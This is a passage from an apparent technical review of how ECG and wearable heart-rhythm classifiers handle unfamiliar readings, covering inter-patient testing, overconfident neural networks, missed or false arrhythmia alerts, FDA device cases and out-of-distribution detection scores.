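**The training data had no waveform like the patient's.** People with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, for example, have an extra electrical path between the atria and the ventricles, so part of the ventricles activates early. The ECG then shows a delta wave, a slurred start to the QRS complex. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) describes the delta wave as a "stable, patient-specific signature" that would make two recordings of the same patient nearly identical in that part of the beat, though recordings taken years apart may differ more. With an imbalance of 471 to 1, even a large dataset contains few such signatures, and a new patient's may match none of them. If this patient develops atrial fibrillation, the waveform will be unfamiliar even though atrial fibrillation is on the classifier's list.

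Smaller differences can have the same effect. *Deep Learning for Personalized Electrocardiogram Diagnosis* (Ding, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists age, sex, body-mass index and genetic predisposition among the factors that make ECGs vary between people. Some of the variation comes from the electrodes. Electrode positions vary across the MIT-BIH recordings because patients' anatomy differed and some had surgical dressings (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification*). A patient's apparent ECG signature may therefore partly reflect where a technician put the electrodes, and it may change if a wearer sticks a new patch two centimetres to the left.

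**The event comes from another illness or a drug.** Heart datasets are labeled for heart conditions, but the heart also responds to events elsewhere in the body. Quer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which resting heart rate rose before doctors diagnosed an infection or a worsening of asthma. A rhythm classifier can correctly label the rhythm as normal in all of these cases, because only the heart rate has changed.

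Drugs can move a reading in either direction. Beta blockers, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and some arrhythmias, slow the heart. Suppose a patient whose heart rate is usually 78 beats per minute, with an SD of 4, takes one and drops to 60. The new reading is 4.5 SD from the patient's own norm, but its distance from the population norm has shrunk from 1.3 SD to 0.5, so it looks more familiar than before. If an overdose caused the same drop, a population detector would be no more likely to flag it.

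**The context was absent from training.** Each patient's distribution is itself a mixture, this time over contexts such as sleep, rest, exertion and fever:

$$p(x \mid \text{patient } i) = \sum_{c} w_{ic}\, p(x \mid \text{patient } i,\ \text{context } c)$$

Here $w_{ic}$ is the share of readings that patient $i$ spends in context $c$. Hospital datasets capture very little of how a patient's readings vary across contexts. PTB-XL has only about 1.2 ten-second recordings per patient, all at rest, so a model trained on it learns a lot about how people differ but almost nothing about how one person changes over a day. A wearable device records thousands of windows a day from each wearer, across all the contexts of daily life.

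The list of contexts may have to be long. In *What Is behind Changes in Resting Heart Rate and Heart Rate Variability?*, Altini and Plews (2021) used 9 million measurements over five years to track how heart rate changes with training intensity, alcohol, the menstrual cycle and sickness. The same context can also affect people differently. Soltani and colleagues divided their participants into four groups by the size of the weekend effect. The median heart rate on weekend nights was 3.2 beats a minute higher in the group with the largest effect and 0.5 lower in the group at the other end. Telling the model that it's Saturday would therefore make it more accurate for some wearers but less accurate for others.

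These routes can overlap. A fever is both an illness and a context, and a patient with an unusual waveform can also have a fever. A detector's score usually doesn't show which route led to a flag.

### The epileptic seizure

Belkhouja and colleagues open their paper on unfamiliar time-series data with an epilepsy patient, for whom a "circumstantial event" produces readings that deviate from the training distribution. They don't specify the event, but it is most likely a seizure. The example shows that whether a reading looks unfamiliar depends heavily on the patient.

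A seizure is a burst of abnormal, synchronised activity in the brain. The brain regulates the heart through the autonomic nervous system, so a seizure that spreads to the regions that regulate the heart can change the heartbeat even when the heart is healthy. Usually the heart speeds up, sometimes before anyone notices other symptoms. In a small number of patients it slows down instead, and can pause for several seconds.

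The same rise in heart rate during a seizure can look familiar in one patient and unfamiliar in another because their usual heart rates differ. In an illustrative example, two patients' heart rates each rise by 30 beats a minute. The first patient's heart rate is usually about 52, with an SD of 3, and reaches 82. The simple detector accepts this reading because it is only 1.7 SD from the example population's mean, although it is 10 SD from the patient's own. The second patient's heart rate is usually about 80, with an SD of 4, and reaches 110. The detector flags this reading because it is 4.5 SD from the population mean.

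The rise also takes time. If the first patient's heart speeds up steadily over half a minute, successive ten-second windows might show rates of about 52, 62, 72 and 82. Many training patients could have produced any one of these windows. Only the sequence is odd, and a detector that scores one window at a time would miss it. But climbing a flight of stairs can produce much the same sequence. A motion sensor would help tell the two apart if the patient is asleep or sitting still, but it is less useful during a convulsion, when the patient is also moving.

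During a convulsion, contracting muscles produce electrical activity at some of the same frequencies as the ECG, and shaking disturbs the optical signal at the wrist. The detector may well flag these windows as noise. That would be correct, but the usual response, asking the wearer to adjust the strap and record again, would be useless to someone having a convulsion. A pause in the heartbeat poses a similar problem. Most models assign a low probability to a flat trace lasting several seconds, but such a trace also looks a lot like the signal from a loose electrode.

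Under the label definition, the seizure may count as familiar, because many classifiers label a fast but regular rhythm as normal, as they do during exercise. Belkhouja and colleagues' formal rule would then treat the reading as familiar, even though they use it as an example of an unfamiliar one. The rule would count it as unfamiliar only if the classifier had to identify the cause and had no label for seizures. A heart classifier's answer of "normal rhythm" would be correct, but it would not alert a carer to the seizure.

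If a patient has frequent seizures and the monitor builds the personal baseline from all past readings, the seizures gradually become part of what is usual for that patient. They can then fall in the table's "usual" rows even though they are still dangerous.

### Testing on new patients

Researchers can measure part of the gap between patients by testing a classifier twice, once on held-back beats from its training patients and once on beats from new patients. If the classifier has learned general features of each arrhythmia, the two results should be similar.

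The usual benchmark is a split of the MIT-BIH database. In *Automatic classification of heartbeats using ECG morphology and heartbeat interval features*, de Chazal, O'Dwyer and Reilly (2004) used 22 of the 44 recordings without pacemakers to develop a classifier and the other 22 to test it. The two classes of early beat that get the most attention are supraventricular ectopic beats, which start above the ventricles, and ventricular ectopic beats, which start inside them.

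On the test recordings, the classifier found 75.9% of the supraventricular beats, but only 38.5% of the beats it labelled as supraventricular were correct. For ventricular beats, the figures were 77.7% and 81.9%. De Chazal and colleagues presented these results as an improvement on earlier systems. According to Silva and colleagues, De Chazal's team showed that including beats from the same patient in both the training and test sets inflates performance, often to nearly 100%.

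Silva and colleagues report that performance drops most for rarer kinds of beat when a system is tested on new patients. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) reports tests of a newer system on MIT-BIH patients absent from its training data. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of beats found with the share of labels that are correct, was 0.950 over all beats but only 0.593 when each class counted equally. The researchers identify fusion beats, in which a normal and a ventricular beat merge, as a particular weakness.

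Overall accuracy hides most of the difficulty of labelling a new patient's beats. Silva and colleagues describe a network that labelled 98.26% of beats correctly when 70% of the data went to training and 30% to testing, and 92.07% in a test on new patients. Accuracy fell by only about six percentage points, but the error rate more than quadrupled, from 1.74% to 7.93%. Normal beats also make up 89% of the test half of de Chazal's split, so a program that labelled every beat normal would score 89% there.

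The mixture argument helps explain why the problem is worst for rare beats. For a given label, the training distribution is an average over only the patients who have that kind of beat. De Chazal's training half contains 415 fusion beats from at most 22 recordings, but most of what they represent may come from only a few patients.

Some networks classify new patients' heartbeats much more accurately. In *Global ECG Classification by Self-Operational Neural Networks with Feature Injection*, Zahid, Kiranyaz and Gabbouj (2022) used the same split. Their network detected 83.4% of supraventricular beats, and 83.5% of the beats it labelled supraventricular were correct. For ventricular beats, the figures were 91.4% and 97.4%. When they swapped the training and test halves, the network still detected 79.4% of supraventricular and 97.4% of ventricular beats. Poor results on new patients therefore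 aren't inevitable, although Zahid and colleagues left out fusion beats, and each half contains only 22 recordings.

The network's inputs may explain part of its success. Besides the shape of the beat, it receives four measures of timing: the interval before the beat, the interval after it, the ratio of the two, and the average interval over the surrounding seconds. Because the ratio compares a beat with its neighbours from the same patient, an early beat looks early whether the patient's heart usually beats 50 or 90 times a minute.

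Good results on new patients from one database may not carry over to another. Guo, Sim and Matuszewski (2018), in *Inter-Patient ECG Classification with Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, reached an F1 score of 62 out of 100 for supraventricular beats on the standard test half of one MIT-BIH database. They then trained the network on both halves and tested it on a second MIT-BIH database, focused on supraventricular arrhythmias. The supraventricular score fell to 14, and the network missed 92% of these beats. The ventricular score fell less, from 90 to 70. Adding recordings from the second database to the training data raised the supraventricular score there to 75. The second database also has a different sampling rate and a different mix of rhythms, so new patients alone can't account for the drop.

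Keeping each patient's recordings on one side of a data split is difficult. Silva and colleagues point out that recordings 201 and 202 in the MIT-BIH database come from the same person, yet de Chazal's split puts one in each half. The Wolff-Parkinson-White study uses a large public collection without patient identifiers, so its researchers had to treat every recording as a separate person. They checked for near-duplicates among the positive cases and ruled them out, but two less similar recordings of one patient could still be on opposite sides of the split.

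A fall in accuracy on new patients also doesn't prove that their readings were unfamiliar. Zahid and colleagues note that supraventricular beats often look so much like normal beats that even experts can't always tell them apart. They describe a patient with 50 such beats in a row, nearly all evenly spaced. Many of the errors on new patients may therefore involve beats with ordinary shapes, which a detector that scored beats by shape would probably accept.

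## Confident wrong predictions and their clinical consequences

A classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its answer, depends on how far a reading lies from the boundaries between labels. A reading can be far from those boundaries and also far from all the training data, so the classifier can be confident about a reading unlike any it was trained on. Withholding low-confidence answers therefore won't catch every unfamiliar reading, which is why a monitor needs a separate detector.

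### Why confidence can rise with distance

The early layers of a neural network turn a signal into a list of numbers called features. The last layer multiplies the features by a set of weights to get one raw score, or logit, per label. Suppose a window gives three labels the logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives the top label a probability of

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} = \frac{7.39}{11.11} = 66.5\%$$

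Now suppose a second window has the same features, but each is five times as large. If the last layer adds no constants, the logits are also five times as large, at 10, 5 and 0, and the top label gets

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + e^5 + e^0} = \frac{22{,}026}{22{,}176} = 99.3\%$$

The second window's features are larger than the first's but have the same proportions, so they don't point to the top label any more specifically. If every training window had features about the size of the first window's, the second window is less familiar, yet the classifier is much more confident about it. Unlike the subtraction in the earlier softmax example, multiplying by five changes the differences between scores. The gap between the top two labels widens from 1 to 5, which raises the odds between them from about 2.7 to 1 to about 148 to 1.

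Smaller features lower the model's confidence. If the features shrink to a fifth of their original size, the logits become 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the top label gets a probability of only 40%. An unfamiliar reading can therefore produce low confidence too, but it doesn't do so reliably.

A simplified example shows how a heart monitor might make a confident wrong prediction. Suppose a classifier for atrial fibrillation uses one feature, the average change $v$ between successive beat intervals in milliseconds, and computes a logit of $(v - 80)/20$. Its training windows have values between 20 and 150. A window with a value of 120 gets a logit of 2 and a sigmoid probability of 88%. Then an electrode comes loose, the software counts bursts of noise as heartbeats, and $v$ jumps to 300. This raises the logit to 11 and the probability to 99.998%, even though 300 is far outside the training range, because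 the formula extends the trend from the training data.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general version of this result. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. A network built from ReLUs and linear operations divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region $r$, it computes its logits with one linear formula:

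$$f(x) = V^r x + a^r$$

The proof multiplies an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, moving it outward along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line can enter each one only once. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually stays in a single region $t$. There the logit of label $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k^t \cdot x) + a_k^t$, where $v_k^t$ is the label's row of weights. As $\alpha$ grows, the gap between the logit of the label with the largest $v_k^t \cdot x$ and every other logit widens, so that label's softmax probability approaches 1.

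The theorem has four main conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear in the way just described. Networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units qualify if they use fully connected, convolutional or residual layers, with max or average pooling.
- No two labels can have identical rows of weights within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak requirement for a normally trained network.
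- The result holds for almost every direction. The exceptions are directions in which two labels tie for the fastest growth.
- Inputs must be able to grow without limit.

The researchers also measured the factor by which they had to multiply images of random noise before a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 28.1 for one trained on house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for two networks trained on everyday pictures.

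Networks can be overconfident even on ordinary, unscaled images. A network trained on ten kinds of everyday object had an average confidence of 95% on new pictures of those objects and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which fit none of its labels. This drop was too small to make confidence a good detector of unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 0.85 and an FPR95 of 78%.

The theorem doesn't transfer directly to heart signals. Hein and colleagues point out that pixel values have a fixed range, so images already violate the last condition. A heart sensor's electronics limit its output too. If software also rescales each window separately, as Ibrahim and colleagues do for BUT QDB, multiplying a window's voltage by five doesn't change the network's input. A strangely shaped window can still produce unusually large features inside the network, and the logit example requires only that. The theorem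 is therefore a good reason not to expect confidence to fall with distance, but it can't be used to predict how confident a particular heart classifier will be about a particular disease.

A common remedy, dividing all logits by a constant called a temperature, doesn't solve the problem. A temperature of 5 lowers the 99.3% in the example to 66.5%, but the probability returns to 99.3% for a window with features 25 times the original size. Hein and colleagues prove that a different design, the radial basis function network, gives every label nearly the same probability when an input is far from all training examples, because it computes its scores from the distance to those examples.

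They also tried training ordinary networks to give low confidence on noise images. For the network trained on everyday objects, average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the minimum with ten labels, but it stayed at 76% on pictures of other everyday objects. A heart classifier would probably show the same pattern. Training on noise should help with a loose electrode, but an unseen infarction looks much more like the training recordings than noise does. This is one reason researchers have developed scores that replace confidence.

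### A confident "no" on every label

A classifier with a sigmoid output for each label can fail differently, by confidently predicting that the patient has none of the diseases on its list. The outward-line argument applies to each label separately. As $\alpha$ grows, a label's probability approaches 1 if $v_k^t \cdot x$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. If $v_k^t \cdot x$ is negative for every label, all the probabilities approach 0.

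For example, suppose the labels are atrial fibrillation, infarction and hypertrophy, and a window gets the logits −1, −2 and −3. The probabilities are 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05. If the features were five times as large, the logits would be −5, −10 and −15, and the highest probability would be 0.007. If we treat the labels as independent, the predicted probability that the patient has none of the three diseases would rise from 61% to 99.3%.

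All three answers may be correct, since a patient in ventricular tachycardia may well have no atrial fibrillation, infarction or hypertrophy. The mistake happens when a screen displays the three correct answers as "normal", or a doctor interprets them that way. Making the probabilities more accurate would not prevent this, because they are not wrong. Wording such as "no atrial fibrillation found" instead of "normal result" would help.

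Designers can also include "normal" as a label, as PTB-XL does. If the network then gives every label a low probability, including "normal", software can detect the contradiction. But if the network has mostly learned to recognise a normal recording by the absence of the listed diseases, it may give an unseen disease a high probability of "normal", which is worse than no answer.

### Confident errors on heart recordings

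Studies of real heart recordings give more mixed results, partly because the labels used to judge a classifier can be wrong. In *A Deep Bayesian Neural Network for Cardiac Arrhythmia Classification with Rejection*, Zhang, Di and colleagues (2022) used 6,877 twelve-lead recordings from 11 hospitals, each with one of nine labels. They kept a tenth of the data for testing, and no patient had recordings in both the training and test sets. They ran each test recording through the network 50 times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and averaged how widely each run spread its probability over the labels. They called this average "data uncertainty". When it is low, the network gives nearly all of its probability to one label on almost every run.

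The researchers then asked an experienced cardiologist to review the 30 wrong predictions with the lowest data uncertainty and the 30 with the highest. Disputed labels accounted for most of the low-uncertainty errors. In one case, the dataset's label was early ventricular beats but the network predicted ST depression, and the cardiologist leaned towards the network's answer. In another, the recording seemed to show both right bundle branch block and an early atrial beat, but the dataset allowed only one label and the network chose the other condition.

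So some confident errors are mistakes in the reference labels. It is less clear how many, since one cardiologist's second opinion is not a gold standard either, particularly if the cardiologist can see the network's answer. The finding also doesn't apply to unseen conditions, because the test recordings came from the same hospitals as the training data and all had labels on the list. If a disease has no label, disagreement between experts can't explain a confident answer naming a different disease.

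The errors with the highest data uncertainty mostly involved noise, such as strong interference or a drifting baseline. Zhang and colleagues describe the drifting recordings as outside the distribution of normal training data, so the network did become less confident on these unfamiliar signals. Keeping only the 45% of predictions with the lowest total uncertainty also raised the average F1 score from 0.66 to 0.87. Confidence can therefore work well on familiar recordings and some noisy ones but be no help with a clean recording of an unknown disease.

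The closest evidence that changed recording conditions cause overconfident errors comes from intensive care. Chen, Javadi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels*, trained a network on diagnostic ECGs and tested it on signals from bedside monitors at a Canadian hospital. Physicians labelled one ten-second segment from each of 984 patients. Among the 869 segments with a normal rhythm or atrial fibrillation, the network detected 89% of the atrial fibrillation, but only 47% of the segments it classified as atrial fibrillation actually showed it.

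The network was also badly calibrated, meaning its probabilities did not match how often it was right. For example, if it gives a group of segments a 90% probability of atrial fibrillation and only 60% of them show it, the gap is 30 percentage points. The average gap was about 15 points overall and between 24 and 28 on noisy segments. The network usually overestimated the probability of atrial fibrillation.

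Chen and colleagues then trained new networks of the same design on 84,614 segments from the intensive care unit, using the first network's answers as labels because they had no human ones. The average gap fell to 9 points, or 8 with a method that removes labels likely to be wrong. An improvement from such imperfect labels suggests that the mismatch between diagnostic ECGs and bedside monitors was part of the original problem. However, the share of atrial fibrillation that the networks found dropped from 89% to 54% and 63%.

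Another part of the problem was that atrial fibrillation appeared in only 14% of the 869 segments. With the same detection rates and equal numbers of both rhythms, about 85% of the first network's atrial fibrillation labels would have been correct instead of 47%. A network trained where a disease is common will also tend to overestimate it where it is rare, even if the signals look identical. The study therefore supports the idea that unfamiliar recording conditions produce overconfident errors, but it doesn't separate their effect from that of the different mix of patients.

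Ibrahim and colleagues' test included both unseen diseases and added noise. Rejecting unsuitable recordings before classification raised the share of correct decisions by 15.0 to 19.4 percentage points compared with classifying everything. They counted any classification of an unsuitable recording as wrong, so the gain doesn't show how many patients would have received a misleading diagnosis.

### A missed dangerous rhythm

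The most serious consequence of a wrong answer is that nobody treats a dangerous rhythm. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, measured how often this might happen if software replaced the technicians who normally read long recordings. They used recordings from 14,606 US patients who had worn a portable two-lead monitor for an average of 14 days. Technicians had already read these recordings during normal care, with the help of older software. The researchers ran DeepRhythmAI, a newer set of neural networks, on the same recordings, and panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists, judged a sample of 5,235 short strips.

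The study counted five kinds of rhythm as critical. DeepRhythmAI missed a critical arrhythmia in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, while the technicians missed one in 44.3 of every 1,000. In a group of this size, that is about 47 patients compared with 647. But the software raised more false alarms, especially for ventricular tachycardia.

| Critical arrhythmia | Patients found by software | Patients found by technicians | Software reports that were correct | Technician reports that were correct |
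|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular tachycardia, 10 seconds or more | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from above the ventricles), 30 seconds or more | 97.3% | 62.9% | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Pause of 3.5 seconds or more | 100% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% |
| Complete block between atria and ventricles | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |

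These results are impressive, but the study's definition of a miss is lenient. The researchers counted a patient as missed only if a reader overlooked every episode of the arrhythmia in the whole recording, so someone with twenty runs of ventricular tachycardia would count as found if the software caught one. They didn't count arrhythmias that both the software and the technicians overlooked, because they took strips only from rhythms that the software or the technicians had reported. At least one author is affiliated with Medicalgorithmics, which makes the monitor and the software.

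Johnson and colleagues did not sort the software's errors by how familiar the signals were, so the study can't show whether unfamiliar readings caused the remaining misses. A very unusual rhythm is the kind that both readers might miss, and it would then be left out of the count. The researchers caution that the software may perform differently on other signals, including those from single-lead devices, which are becoming more common.

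If a detector withholds the software's answer and sends the whole recording to a technician, a missed arrhythmia may become more likely. The technicians' risk of a miss was 7.8 times the software's in recordings of one or two days and 17.9 times in those of eight days or more. Checking one flagged strip is much easier than reading two weeks of heartbeats, so technicians may do better with flags than these figures suggest.

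### A wrong diagnosis

A monitor can also detect a dangerous rhythm but misclassify it. When Johnson and colleagues stopped counting confusions between critical arrhythmias as misses, the software's miss rate fell from 3.2 to 2.3 per 1,000 patients and the technicians' fell from 44.3 to 39.4. The software therefore mistook one critical arrhythmia for another in about 0.9 patients per 1,000, compared with 4.9 for the technicians.

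Misidentifying a heart rhythm can lead to the wrong treatment. Verapamil, a drug that can stop some supraventricular tachycardias, can cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure in a patient who actually has ventricular tachycardia. A false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation may lead a doctor to prescribe an anticoagulant, which prevents clots but increases the risk of serious bleeding.

Even a correct label can mislead if it leaves out something important. In a patient with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, atrial fibrillation can reach the ventricles through an extra electrical path. Some of the drugs doctors normally use to slow the heart in atrial fibrillation can then make it beat faster and trigger ventricular fibrillation. A classifier with no label for the syndrome could correctly identify atrial fibrillation with 99% confidence but miss the condition that makes these drugs dangerous.

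A doctor who looks at the trace can catch many of these errors. In the system that Johnson and colleagues propose, software analyzes everything and physicians confirm the episodes it selects. A physician would still see a rhythm that the software misnames, but might never see one that it labels normal. Confidently labeling an unfamiliar disease as normal is therefore more dangerous than confidently misdiagnosing it, at least when someone checks every diagnosis.

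The concern with consumer watches is mostly overtreatment. *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies* describes the argument that repeated screening of low-risk people leads to extra medical visits, overdiagnosis and overtreatment. That seems plausible, but it applies to screening in general and would hold even if every notification were correct, since doctors may treat brief atrial fibrillation that would never have caused harm. Documented cases in which an unfamiliar reading led to the wrong treatment are hard to find.

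### False reassurance

When a monitor gives no warning, someone with symptoms may decide it is safe to delay seeking care. In the Apple Heart Study, 419,297 people without known atrial fibrillation agreed to let a watch check their pulse for irregular rhythms. According to the review *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*, only 2,161 of them, or 0.52%, received a notification over a median of 117 days. Many of the other 99.5% may have taken the lack of a notification as good news.

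The study sent ECG patches only to people who had received a notification, so it could not count the atrial fibrillation that the watch missed in everyone else. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* states that the sensitivity of such watches for atrial fibrillation is unknown in different populations. The American College of Cardiology's *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices* (2022) notes that optical detection of irregular rhythms works during periods of inactivity and that detection during active motion remains a challenge. Such a watch may not notify a wearer who has an episode during a run, because it isn't analysing the rhythm then.

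The clearest reports of harm come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2022 its inspectors visited iRhythm, which makes the Zio AT, a patch that sends heart rhythms to a monitoring service. The inspection record, FDA (2022), describes a complaint about a patient who lost consciousness during 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia. The device did not report the episode until a week later. Another patient died after ventricular tachycardia and ventricular fibrillation. The doctor had asked to be notified of such events immediately but was notified eight days later.

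The cause was a limit on transmissions. According to the warning letter that followed, FDA's *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023), each device stopped sending after 500 automatically detected events and 100 events triggered by the patient. Complaints about the limit included reports of two deaths. The inspectors counted 28 complaints since June 2019 about episodes that were severe enough to report to a doctor during monitoring but were blocked by the limit.

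Patients could not tell when the device had reached the limit, because it gave no sign. The patient manual explained that the patch and its transmitter don't flash or make noise when they are working normally, so silence could mean that all was well or that the device had stopped reporting. iRhythm called the limit a design limitation, while the FDA objected that devices were reaching it more often than expected. Medical Device Network's *iRhythm secures 510(k) clearance for Zio device updates after FDA warning* reports that iRhythm later obtained FDA clearance for updates to the device.

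A second case involves Philips, which runs a similar monitoring service. From July 2022 to July 2024, its software failed to send some ECG events to the technicians who should have reviewed them. FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the problem. FDA's database entry, *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), reports that an analysis step had been switched off, gives the cause as "use error", and lists 41,282 affected customers. Philips describes the fault as a software configuration issue and says the service now works normally.

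In both cases, the failure was in delivering results, so neither is evidence of harm from unfamiliar readings. The unreported Philips events included atrial fibrillation, ventricular tachycardia and heart block that the algorithm had correctly picked out for review, or at least labelled as such. The Zio AT's limit applied to arrhythmias it had already detected. A detector for unfamiliar readings would not have fixed either problem. Reports of injury and death also don't prove that a faster warning would have prevented them.

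The cases are still relevant to designing such a detector, because its flags have to be sent through the same channel as any other result. If each flagged ten-second window counted as an event, the earlier patient with a usual heart rate of 95, whom a population detector flags all day, would use up 500 transmissions in less than an hour and a half. A real arrhythmia the next day would go unreported.

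The lack of regulatory reports about unfamiliar readings is only weak evidence that they rarely cause harm. If a classifier confidently labels an arrhythmia as normal, there is no recorded detection for investigators to find, as there would be if the device had detected the arrhythmia but failed to report it. Investigators would have to re-read the original signal to find the error, and then establish that it happened because the training data contained nothing similar.

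### False alarms

A false alarm often leads to a consultation, a longer recording and days of worry. In the Apple study, a notification led to a video consultation and an ECG patch sent by post. Of the 2,161 people notified, only 450 returned a patch with usable data, and the patches detected atrial fibrillation in 153 of those 450 (34%).

The other 66% were not necessarily false alarms. Early atrial fibrillation often comes and goes, according to *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* (2021). Because the patch arrived after the notification, an episode may have triggered the notification and ended long before the patch went on.

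Comparing the watch and the patch at the same moment avoids this problem. *Remote Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring in the Era of Smart Wearables* reports that when a notification arrived while the person was wearing a patch, the ECG showed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time (95% confidence interval 76% to 92%). By this measure, about one notification in six was false. The proportion may be higher for first notifications, because people who receive another one during the week they wear the patch are more likely to have frequent atrial fibrillation.

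The Fitbit Heart Study used a similar design with 455,699 people, about 1% of whom received a notification. A patch worn later detected atrial fibrillation in 32% of the people it tested, almost the same share as in the Apple study. But when participants wore the patch and the Fitbit at the same time, 98.2% of notifications were correct. *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices* (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022) reports 97.0% for participants aged 65 or over.

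The notification rules may explain some of the difference between 84% and 98%. *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches* describes the Fitbit rule as stricter because it requires at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm, while Apple's relies on several one-minute checks within 48 hours. A stricter rule filters out brief disturbances but also misses shorter episodes of real atrial fibrillation. The participants also differed, so the two percentages can't be used to rank the devices.

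Even a small error rate can affect many people, because roughly half a billion watches have optical pulse sensors. If their owners received notifications at the Apple study's rate and 16% of those were false, about 400,000 people would get a false alarm within four months. The true figure depends heavily on the owners' ages, because 3.2% of Apple study participants aged 65 or over received a notification, about six times the overall rate.

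False alarms are also the main drawback of the software that Johnson and colleagues tested. It produced 12 false reports of critical arrhythmias per 1,000 days of monitoring, or about one for every 6 recordings. Technicians produced 5, or about one for every 14 recordings. A physician sees the software's strip and can dismiss it before the patient hears about it. A watch notifies its owner directly, so the owner starts worrying before anyone has checked the trace.

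These figures don't measure how many false alarms came from unfamiliar readings. Frequent early beats probably caused some of the watch notifications, because they make the pulse irregular, but whether they were unfamiliar depends on the manufacturer's training data. Skin tone is another possible factor. *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias* reports that optical sensors are less accurate for some skin tones and criticises the Fitbit researchers for comparing age groups but not racial groups. If the training data included few people with dark skin, their readings could be unfamiliar for a reason unrelated to their hearts.

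The studies' main figures are counts of notifications and arrhythmias, and don't measure anxiety. A week on the patch without any sign of atrial fibrillation may not end the worry, because the wearer still doesn't know whether the watch was wrong or the arrhythmia didn't come back that week.

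## How detectors score unfamiliar readings

A detector reduces each reading to a single number, called a score. It can calculate the score from the classifier's outputs, from the features inside the classifier, from a separate model of the signal, or from the disagreement between several classifiers. Each approach relies on an assumption about how unfamiliar readings differ from familiar ones, and fails on readings that don't fit it. In this report, higher scores mean less familiar readings. Many papers use the opposite convention, so some formulas below have the opposite sign from the originals.

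### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest score uses the probability of the classifier's top label:

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_i p_i$$

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced this score as a baseline for other methods to improve on. It relies on the top probability tending to be lower on unfamiliar readings. The probability doesn't have to be accurate, because an overconfident classifier can still rank many pairs correctly. The score fails on the window from the previous section whose features are five times as large as usual, because the top probability rises from 66.5% to 99.3%.

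Gungor and colleagues also tested ODIN, which divides the logits by a temperature and slightly changes the input before computing the top probability. The temperature doesn't change which of the two windows gets the higher top probability.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the logits $z_i$ directly:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

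Liu and colleagues define a reading's energy as the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its logits. A higher energy means a less familiar reading. Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Two windows with logits of (3, 1, 0) and (−4, −6, −7) have identical softmax probabilities, but their energies are −3.17 and 3.83. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a network trained on pictures of everyday objects. Its top probability was 1.00 for a picture of such an object and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

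Energy doesn't solve the problem of enlarged features, though. For logits of (2, 1, 0) and (10, 5, 0), it gives

$$-\log(e^2 + e^1 + e^0) = -2.41 \qquad -\log(e^{10} + e^5 + e^0) = -10.01$$

so it rates the enlarged window as much more familiar than the ordinary one. The largest logit dominates the sum, and anything that inflates it lowers the energy.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy is nevertheless "theoretically aligned" with the probability density of the inputs, because training lowers the energy of the training data. This argument has a gap. For a reading with true label $y$, training minimises

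$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

Adding 7 to every logit lowers a reading's energy by 7 but leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged, so ordinary training doesn't determine the energy of any reading, even a familiar one.

In practice, training usually does lower the energy of training data, but indirectly. Each training step pushes the true label's logit up and the other logits down by the same total amount. If this moves the logits from (0, 0, 0) to (4, −2, −2), their average stays at zero but the energy falls from −1.10 to −4.00, because energy depends mostly on the largest logit. Nothing in this process raises the energy of readings outside the training data.

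The energy score still did better than the top probability in most of Liu and colleagues' image tests. For a network trained on everyday objects, using energy reduced the average FPR95 across six sets of unfamiliar images from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell for textures and house numbers.

Liu and colleagues also retrained the network with unfamiliar images from a collection of 80 million web images. They penalised the network when a familiar image had energy above one limit or an unfamiliar image had energy below another, which reduced the average FPR95 to 3.3%. A designer of heart monitors would also have to choose unfamiliar examples for training, and could not include a disease that nobody had thought of.

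### Clipping large activations

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, addressed enlarged features more directly. They looked at the activations, or feature values, in the layer just before the logits. On familiar images, the average activation was about the same for every feature. On unfamiliar images it varied much more, with some very large values. ReAct therefore limits each activation $h_j$ to a maximum $c$ before computing the logits:

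$$\bar{h}_j = \min(h_j, c)$$

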